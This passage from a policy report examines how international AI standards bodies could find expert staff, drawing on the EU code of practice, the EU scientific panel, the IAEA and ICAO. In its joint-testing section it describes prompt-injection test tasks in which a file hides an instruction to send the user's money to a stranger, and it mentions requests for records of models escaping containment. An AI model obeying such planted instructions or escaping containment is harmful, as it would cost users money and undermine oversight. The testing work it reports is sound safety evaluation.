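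Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, offers time on public supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. A researcher can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) through the Gateway route, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The largest projects can ask for 1.4 million. The UK government set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, for this year's open call, which closed on 17 July.

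These awards can be converted into training runs. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that, so

$$\text{operations} = \text{GPU-hours} \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4$$

The last column below shows how many such awards it would take to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's and New York's laws.

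| British award | GPU-hours | Training operations | Awards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway project | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | About 6,900 |
| Largest open-call project | 1,400,000 | 2.0 × 10^24 | About 50 |
| The whole 2026 open call | 8,000,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | About 9 |

If all the winners of the open call pooled their hours, they could train one model just past 10^25 operations, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The gap to the frontier is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. But training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would still take about 2,000 Gateway awards, and the developer would have used more compute on earlier experiments.

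The smallest British award, Gateway, is far too small to train a frontier model, but it would almost cover a thorough hacking test of a downloadable one. It would run an eight-chip server for 52 days. At an assumed 5,000 tokens a second, the server would process about 22 billion tokens. A full round of AISI's hacking tests, at the maximum budgets used earlier, takes 25 billion.

Computing time wouldn't help with testing a closed model, because the tester usually needs money rather than chips. One middle-sized British route offers 50,000 to 150,000 hours of computing but no money, according to UKRI, the agency that funds British research. The large awards in the open call were for scientific uses of AI, in fields such as materials, fusion and medicine, so a professor who wanted to check developers' safety claims would have had trouble qualifying.

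Britain has promised £1 billion to expand its public computing twenty-fold in five years. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, a rate that would multiply it about 4,000 times over five years. That rate probably won't last that long, but public schemes are still unlikely to catch up by buying chips.

### Standards work with and without the chips

Experiments on frontier training need a developer's resources, and most research groups cannot afford to test a closed model with billions of tokens per attempt. Checking what a company says about its own training mostly requires access to the company's records. A professor would need the logs to check a claim about training compute, but could do the check on a laptop.

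Much of the rest needs neither. Take the rule discussed earlier that would ban any model able to complete AISI's simulated attack more than 20 per cent of the time. Ten attempts are too few to apply it. The number needed to measure a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a rate near 20 per cent to within 10 points takes 62 attempts. At the $85 an attempt that AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost a little over $5,000. The committee needs someone who would think to do this calculation, and university statistics departments have many such people.

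Legal and organisational work is similar. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined a single commitment in the EU's code for AI developers, which requires companies to specify who internally is responsible for managing serious risks. The report interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. It separates four jobs: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and giving assurance that the system works. A company law professor could have done this work without examining an AI model.

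Universities also employ the security researchers and biologists a committee needs, who can do most of this work with an ordinary account or a model from last winter.

### The EU code of practice

Academics have already drafted rules for frontier developers. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice spells out how to meet them. In July 2024 the European AI Office invited academics and other independent experts to "volunteer" to lead the drafting of the code. Its *Call for expression of interest* (2024) described weekly work with intensive periods and offered logistical help from a contractor. The office then chose thirteen people for their expertise, ability to do the job and independence.

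Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on reducing risks. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the one on assessing them. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works at Stanford, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, led the work on transparency and copyright. Several vice-chairs were still doctoral students, including Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up Britain's AISI.

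The thirteen chairs could not hold financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, a total of 1,117, or about 86 per chair. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they said that the short time since the first round of comments had limited what they could do.

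Developers got more access than other participants. They could join the working groups like everyone else, and they had their own workshops with the chairs, the first in October 2024. The AI Office held these workshops because the code applied to developers, and it promised to share the minutes. At the IAEA, by contrast, industry representatives comment as observers, and states' comments take precedence.

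The companies used their access. Meta complained in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft had a simpler structure and a shorter list of risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. Large-scale illegal discrimination moved from that list to a list of risks for developers to consider. The risks left on the mandatory list were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

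Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, and its partner LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). Outsiders can't prove that the companies caused any particular cut, because hundreds of other bodies commented on the same drafts. But in June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made the more specific charge that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process, when others had little time to respond.

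The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Whether or not they were right, the complaint shows a weakness in relying on volunteers. Thirteen people with other jobs can't process a thousand submissions by themselves, and whoever helps them has some influence on what they read.

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about nine months after the first meeting and about two months late. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

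The academics were fast compared with the IAEA, whose guides take at least 23 months to reach their final committee review. They also produced a text the leading developers would accept, though a company is more likely to sign a text that requires little beyond what it already does. The drafters left the hardest numbers to the companies. Each developer defines its own risk levels, decides which are acceptable and justifies its choice. Some of this was sensible caution about a technology that changes every few months. It is also what one would expect from drafters who had never tested an unreleased model, since setting thresholds depends on such testing more than any other part of a standard does.

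### The scientific panel

The EU chose its scientific panel more formally, because the law gives the panel a role in enforcement. The European Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight fields, including evaluation and measuring compute. Most members work in universities, according to the Commission, and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society.

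The rules allowed up to three nationals of each EU country and asked for at least one where a suitable person applied. The published list includes at least one person from every EU country. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for the proposal in this report, because few of those governments could supply a frontier AI specialist from their own staff. Eleven members come from outside the EU and the wider European Economic Area, including two Americans and one person from China.

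The pool is narrower than the map suggests. Four of the code's thirteen drafters, including Bengio and Samwald, are also on the panel. Ten panel members belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. Five, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of a single Cambridge centre. Some of the members with the most experience testing frontier models come from outside universities. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both of which evaluate models, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR.

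Panel members can get information that most academics never see. A member who is rapporteur for a task can, with the backing of a third of the panel, ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and may refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task can see the developer's response, through a secure system, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission can also appoint members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

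The panel is too new to judge by its results. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of its containment and explain what they had changed since. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and was still settling the scope of its first studies.

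### Company grants and second jobs

Many academics in AI hold company grants, consult for developers or, like Zico Kolter, also have a role at one. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that industry's dominance is already affecting what safety researchers choose to study. Researchers' personal finances don't reveal that kind of influence.

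The EU panel bars anyone employed by or under contract to an AI provider during the two-year term. Kolter couldn't join without leaving OpenAI's board. Former employees can join, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI. Members must declare their jobs, consultancies, advisory posts and research support from the past five years, and any larger shareholdings. The form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers research support to both applicants and their institutions, and the Commission publishes the answers.

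A company grant to a professor's department therefore seems to be something to declare, not an automatic bar. This is reasonable because a professor who loses a grant for students and equipment still has a salary, whereas a manager on leave who holds a developer's shares has a personal financial interest in every clause. A committee that excluded everyone whose university had taken a developer's money would lose many of the people who understand the models. It could still prevent one company's grantees from controlling the wording of a clause, which is easy to arrange if the declarations are public and the drafting group is mixed.

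Finding time is a harder problem for university researchers than money from companies. The EU reimburses panel members' travel and pays those who act as rapporteur or contributor on tasks the AI Office has requested. Members can also raise an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but the rules provide no fee for that. They therefore have to find unpaid time for their own questions, which may be ones the office hadn't thought to ask.

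Universities promote people for papers and grants. A young researcher who spends a quarter of her week on comment tables for four years will have less to show a promotion committee than a colleague who did no standards work. Standards committees will therefore probably draw established professors, who can spare the time but are often furthest from the daily work with models, and doctoral students who don't yet know that the work can hurt their careers.

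A professor also speaks only for herself. The hypothetical nuclear delegate could speak for her country because she had consulted people at home. An academic nominee would need someone in a ministry to do that consulting for her, or the other delegates would learn her views but not what her government would do. The IAEA's commission allows each member to bring a technical adviser, and sending an official with an academic adviser may work better than sending an academic alone.

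### Paying, admitting and accrediting

Buying academics' time would be cheap. Suppose half of the 150 seats in the earlier illustration went to academics, each for a quarter of the week, and a professor costs a university £150,000 a year with overheads. Releasing all 75 would cost about £2.8 million a year, less than 5 per cent of AISI's annual budget before the October increase. Governments could pay this to the universities on condition that committee work counted towards promotion. The US law that lets agencies borrow university staff already provides a way to do this.

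Giving university researchers access would also take few resources. One per cent of the hours in Britain's 2026 open call would give eight groups a Gateway-sized award each, reserved for testing models. For closed models, a government could seat a few cleared academics beside its own testers, under the same duty of confidence. The academics couldn't publish everything they saw, which removes part of the reason for choosing them. An agreement that let them publish their methods and overall verdict, but not the dangerous details, would preserve most of that benefit.

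Groups that do this work full time could go further and become accredited evaluators. A public body would check their skill, security and sources of income, and developers would then have to admit them. The EU already has parts of such a system. Its code calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for public capacity to verify companies' reports of compute and evaluation results. The letter notes that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

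The FAA's arrangement with Boeing showed that who picks the evaluator matters as much as who accredits it. If developers can choose among ten accredited university groups, they may never choose the strictest one. A public body could instead assign a group to each model and pay it from a fee charged to every developer, so that a group that failed one company's model could still expect to test the next one.

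## Could a shared international staff replace national expertise?

A government with no expert to nominate could rely on the permanent staff of an international organisation, called a secretariat, who take no instructions from any member state. A country with no AI testers could then use the same ones as its neighbours. The IAEA and ICAO have had such staff for decades, but both still borrow much of their expertise from governments.

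### What the secretariats do

The IAEA's safety officers do more than manage the drafting of standards. In a 2026 vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safety Officer(P4)*, the agency also wanted someone who could advise states on applying them.

Much of that advice comes through missions. When a country asks for a review of its nuclear regulator, IAEA staff organise the visit, but most of the reviewers are senior regulators from other countries. They spend a week or two comparing the host's practice with the agency's standards, then recommend changes. The IAEA also trains the staff of new regulators, which matters most to countries buying their first reactor.

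The IAEA's laboratories, at Seibersdorf near Vienna and in Monaco, send national laboratories samples that contain a known amount of radioactivity. A laboratory that reports the wrong amount learns that its equipment or method has a problem. A central AI staff could do something similar by sending every institute the same model and tasks, then looking for scores that differ markedly from the rest.

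All this costs less than one might expect. The regular budget, which member states have to pay, is €442.1 million for 2026, and about a tenth goes to safety and security. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) divides that tenth as follows, with the extra money that the agency hopes to raise from donors:

| Work | Regular budget, 2026 (€ million) | Extra money sought (€ million) |
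|---|---|---|
| Safety of nuclear installations | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Radiation and transport safety | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Emergency preparedness | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Waste and environmental safety | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear security | 7.3 | 43.0 |
| Management and shared services | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 42.8 | 61.3 |

The agency relies on donors for 85 per cent of what it wants to spend on nuclear security, which includes protecting material against theft. An AI agency that advised on preventing the theft of model weights could easily become as dependent on donors.

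The agency had 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). That count isn't split by department, but the number working on safety can be roughly estimated from the budget. Staff account for 74 per cent of the agency's running costs, or about €285,000 per regular professional, including support staff. At that rate, the budgets of the four safety programmes in the table would cover about 80 professionals. Donors fund some more.

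The core staff behind the world's nuclear safety standards may be smaller than AISI's technical team. A small staff is enough because they mostly edit and organise, and because about 30 countries with reactors have people who can do the engineering.

ICAO has no laboratories. Its several hundred staff in Montreal and seven regional offices support the expert panels, audit states and help to train inspectors. States contributed about 318 million Canadian dollars for 2023 to 2025, or 106 million a year for all its work. For the next three years, ICAO (2025) offered its members options from a cash freeze at 316 million to 405 million. Its brochure listed accident investigation and aircraft noise certification among the areas of expertise at risk.

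### Experts on loan

The IAEA and ICAO both add to their staff with people whom governments lend and continue to pay. The IAEA calls them cost-free experts, and ICAO borrows some of its auditors this way. Sixteen states, including China, Russia and the United States, also have arrangements to send junior professionals to the IAEA at their own expense, and states funded 57 of them in the two years to June 2025. The IAEA also had 280 consultants under contract.

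Borrowing staff from governments would be the quickest way for a young AI agency to get good people. A tester could come from London for a year without giving up her job, and the agency wouldn't have to match her salary. But only governments with testers can lend them. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied on more than a hundred military officers whom governments lent free of charge. Most came from richer countries, poorer members objected, and the General Assembly made the department phase them out.

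An AI agency would have a worse version of this problem if developers lent it staff. Aviation already has a mild version. At ICAO's assembly in 2025, Airbus and Boeing joined about a dozen governments in pledging voluntary support, according to Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief*. Few people would object to Boeing helping to train inspectors in a poor country, but a Boeing engineer on loan to write the clause on disclosing changes like MCAS would have a conflict of interest.

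### How aviation shares inspectors

Some groups of countries have gone further and share part of the regulator itself. An office in Vanuatu sends inspectors to Pacific island states that don't have enough work for a full-time inspector. The East African Community's aviation safety agency, in Uganda, helps members align their rules and borrow each other's inspectors. Six small Eastern Caribbean states share a single aviation authority.

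The strongest example of pooled expertise is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Cologne, which has around 800 staff and serves 31 countries. It certifies aircraft designs for all of them and drafts the technical rules, which the European Commission then adopts. Fees from industry cover more than half its costs. National authorities still license pilots and supervise airlines, though since 2018 states have been able to transfer some of that work to EASA.

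States remain responsible for safety no matter how much expertise they pool. Each also keeps the power to ground an aircraft or prosecute an operator, because a national court has to impose any penalty that an international inspector recommends.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the best evidence that small countries can challenge a much larger one by pooling their experts. After the 737 MAX crashes, EASA's engineers insisted that Europe conduct its own examination of the changes to the aircraft. A country like Estonia or Malta could not have done that alone.

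Pooling staff can also weaken national expertise. Britain left the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) at the end of 2020, nearly two decades after the agency took over the certification of aircraft designs. The British authority had to rebuild that skill, but it could recruit from the many engineers in the country's large aerospace industry. A country that had left all its AI testing to a shared agency would have fewer places to recruit experts.

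### Shared bodies for AI

Three international efforts on AI already pool experts in some form.

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest such effort. World leaders asked for it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 people wrote it. Nearly all of them work at universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and none work at a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed a draft.

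An advisory panel also commented, but it gave only technical feedback, and the writers had the final say. The panel had one representative each from the EU, the UN, the OECD and 29 countries, not including the United States. Australia sent a research director from its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

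The British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat has nine people at AISI and five at Mila, a Quebec research institute. One country's institute therefore supplies most of the support staff for a report meant to express a shared international view. This has worked so far, perhaps because the report isn't binding.

The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts* reports that the Secretary-General recommended the members and the United States requested a recorded vote. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Two are American and two are Chinese.

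The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel concluded that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

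Twenty-one UN officials supported the panel's work, most of them as part of a larger job elsewhere. Three helped with drafting, and two handled fundraising and logistics. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic fund, gave money or help in kind, and the secretariat acknowledges that the panel couldn't have done its job without them.

The two bodies also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the safety report. A third international body would probably approach the same people.

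### A joint test

The network of AI safety institutes is the only one of the three that tests models. It has published three joint exercises. The third and largest, from July 2025, looked at AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of just answering questions.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents run by several institutes, in which Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes assembled about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. In one kind of task, a user asks for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent fails if it obeys the instruction, even partly. Two models acted as agents, two others marked the results,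 and people who spoke each language marked them again.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. The highest scores in an earlier exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, were about 99 per cent, but it used different models and topics.

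Two AI judges disagreed with the human markers on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and in most languages the judges were more lenient. If an agent really passes 40 of 100 tasks, and a judge wrongly fails 4 of those and wrongly passes 19 of the rest, the judge disagrees with the human on 23 tasks and reports a pass rate of 55 per cent. A small institute that relied on AI judges, as many will have to, could make a model look much safer than it is.

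Britain led the hacking tests, and Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran some. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI later found that stronger models gained a lot from bigger budgets, so a committee that had copied the 2025 limit into a standard would have been out of date within a year. The institutes instead recommended testing where extra tokens stop helping and setting the limit beyond that point.

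Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the records of all ten members and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and tools for them, translated the test into Kiswahili and marked the answers, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks. Neither Kenya nor Canada has documented model runs in any of the three exercises, so the pattern isn't simply a divide between rich and poor countries. The records can't show whether the two countries chose those roles.

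The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were among the people best placed to notice this, but they had little control over how the judges worked. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of the work. That would be slower than leaving it to Singapore, but more people would learn how to run a test.

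No later joint exercise had been found as of November 2026. That July the network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which is voluntary and covers elicitation, record-keeping and fixing faulty tests. The network has no pooled staff like the IAEA's. Each institute pays its own people, and Britain coordinates. That February NIST promised that the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, which is normal for a national delegation but would be a breach of duty for an international civil servant.

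Set beside the older bodies, the AI ones stop short of writing rules:

| Body | New tests or research | Assessing the evidence | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA secretariat | Some, in its laboratories | Yes | Helps to draft them, for states to approve |
| EASA | Examines aircraft designs | Yes | Drafts them, for the European Commission to adopt |
| International AI Safety Report | Very little | Yes | None |
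| UN panel | None | Yes | None |
| Network of institutes | Joint tests | Of test methods | Advice only |

The first two AI bodies could tell a committee what researchers agree on, but not whether 12 steps or 20 is the right limit for a simulated attack, or what a model released last week can do. The safety report, for example, came out two months before Claude Mythos Preview.

### What pooling would gain

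A shared staff would mainly reduce the number of scarce specialists needed. In the earlier illustration, five committees needed about 300 supporters with practical experience of training or testing models, each giving one day a week. A common secretariat could provide the same hours with 60 full-time specialists, a fifth as many, and all 30 states could consult them.

Small states would gain most from a shared international staff, because a country with nobody who can judge a test could put its questions to experts who don't represent any government. The IAEA's professional staff come from 108 of its 180 member states, so the other 72 use its services without having a national on that staff.

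A shared international staff would not necessarily be better paid than a national one. UN organisations set professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, which has meant the American one. A new UN agency would therefore offer salaries close to those that already make hiring hard for the American testing centre, though largely free of income tax. States could avoid this limit by founding the agency outside the UN system. At $500,000 each, including overheads, 60 specialists would cost $30 million a year, well under half of AISI's budget before its October increase. Thirty governments could fund that between them, but it is less certain that they would agree to pay international officials several times what their own officials earn.

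A shared international staff would need fewer access agreements with AI developers. If 30 governments each negotiated with five developers, they would need 150 agreements, while a single agency would need five. A company worried about leaks would also find it easier to trust one secure office than 30.

### What it can't replace

A state still has to decide whether to believe the secretariat. Suppose the agency's testers recommend a limit of 20 steps on the simulated attack, and a developer tells the finance minister that the country would lose its new data centre as a result. Someone in that government has to read the test report and judge whether the company's objection is sound. One or two people could do this, but without them the minister will listen to whoever is available. The hypothetical nuclear delegate was in the same position over her eighteen-month delay.

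An international AI secretariat would also have to recruit its specialists, most likely from developers or national institutes. The IAEA normally limits its professionals to about seven years, and many come from a national regulator or laboratory and return to one afterwards. This brings the agency fresh knowledge and gives the regulator staff who know how standards work. In frontier AI, specialists would largely come from developers and return to them, so the secretariat would have the same conflicts of interest that national institutes already have. Hiring from the institutes instead would shift the shortage to them. If a new agency hired 20 testers from Britain's AISI, the institute would lose up to a fifth of its technical staff. AISI itself has already drawn people away from the EU's AI Office.

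Access to models and secret information may be the hardest part of relying on an international staff. The American order in June stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, and an international staff consists mostly of foreigners wherever it has its office. Security agencies would be at least as cautious. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA had to work out how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear bomb. It brought in weapons specialists from states that already had nuclear weapons, because it couldn't let ordinary inspectors learn the designs. An AI agency would probably also have to leave the secret part of testing models for biological weapons risks to national experts with security clearances.

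Rivalry between the United States and China would also limit hiring. The IAEA's experience is fairly encouraging. In June 2025, more than three years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, its regular professional staff included 98 Americans, 44 Russians and 39 Chinese. Under its statute, the agency must hire first for competence and then for wide geographical spread, and it manages both.

But reactor safety is mostly not secret, and the IAEA's safety officers don't need to see the newest American design before its maker sells it. AI testers do need to see the newest models before release. Washington is unlikely to let a Chinese official examine an unreleased American model, and Beijing is unlikely to do the reverse. A secretariat could give access to some staff and not others, but that would create two classes of official. It could also restrict itself to released and downloadable models,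 which American and Chinese staff could work on together. Work on those models would cover test methods, languages and much of elicitation, but not the thresholds for the newest models.

### Where would an AI agency find its staff?

Proposals for an international AI agency tend to describe its powers in more detail than its payroll. They would draw on quite different people.

Belfield's "IAEA for AI" would align and monitor national regulatory systems. Like ICAO's auditors, its staff would check whether a country licenses models properly and has qualified inspectors, rather than test models as AISI's staff do. That takes fewer people with experience of training models, so in theory this agency would be the easiest of these to staff. But ICAO's auditors mostly learned the work in national aviation authorities. Hardly any country has a frontier AI regulator yet, and the 71 people who enforce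 the EU's rules on models are busy. The agency would have to train auditors from scratch or wait until national regulators had trained some.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would write standards itself, so the organization would need the 60 specialists. It would compete with other recruiters for them in London, Brussels, San Francisco and the nonprofit evaluators.

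The same paper describes an AI Safety Project, a large joint research effort modelled partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN has a few thousand staff and many more visiting scientists, whose home universities keep paying them. Academics would probably come on those terms if the project had enough computing power, since most of them have so little. The paper warns, though, that the project could pull safety researchers away from the developers, where they may do more good, and that companies might not want to share their models with it. Visitors could produce knowledge that a committee needs, but they wouldn't be there to answer its questions by the next meeting.

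Hassabis's standards body is the most convincing proposal on recruitment, because industry money would let it compete for the best people. But by the time other countries joined, its staff, tests and working practices would be American, and its largest funders would be the companies it tested. Like aviation authorities that accept FAA certificates, those countries would need their own experts to judge when to stop accepting its results.

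The Finnish and Norwegian proposal for a body to monitor AI safety has the broadest backing of the five, but most of its supporters have few or no testers to lend. The body could start with a dozen people on loan from the institutes, who would work on downloadable models and send the same tests to national teams, as the IAEA's laboratories do with their samples. A staff of that size could catch a bad test, but it would need a developer's invitation to examine an unreleased model, and companies have so far invited mainly governments that had already built a team.
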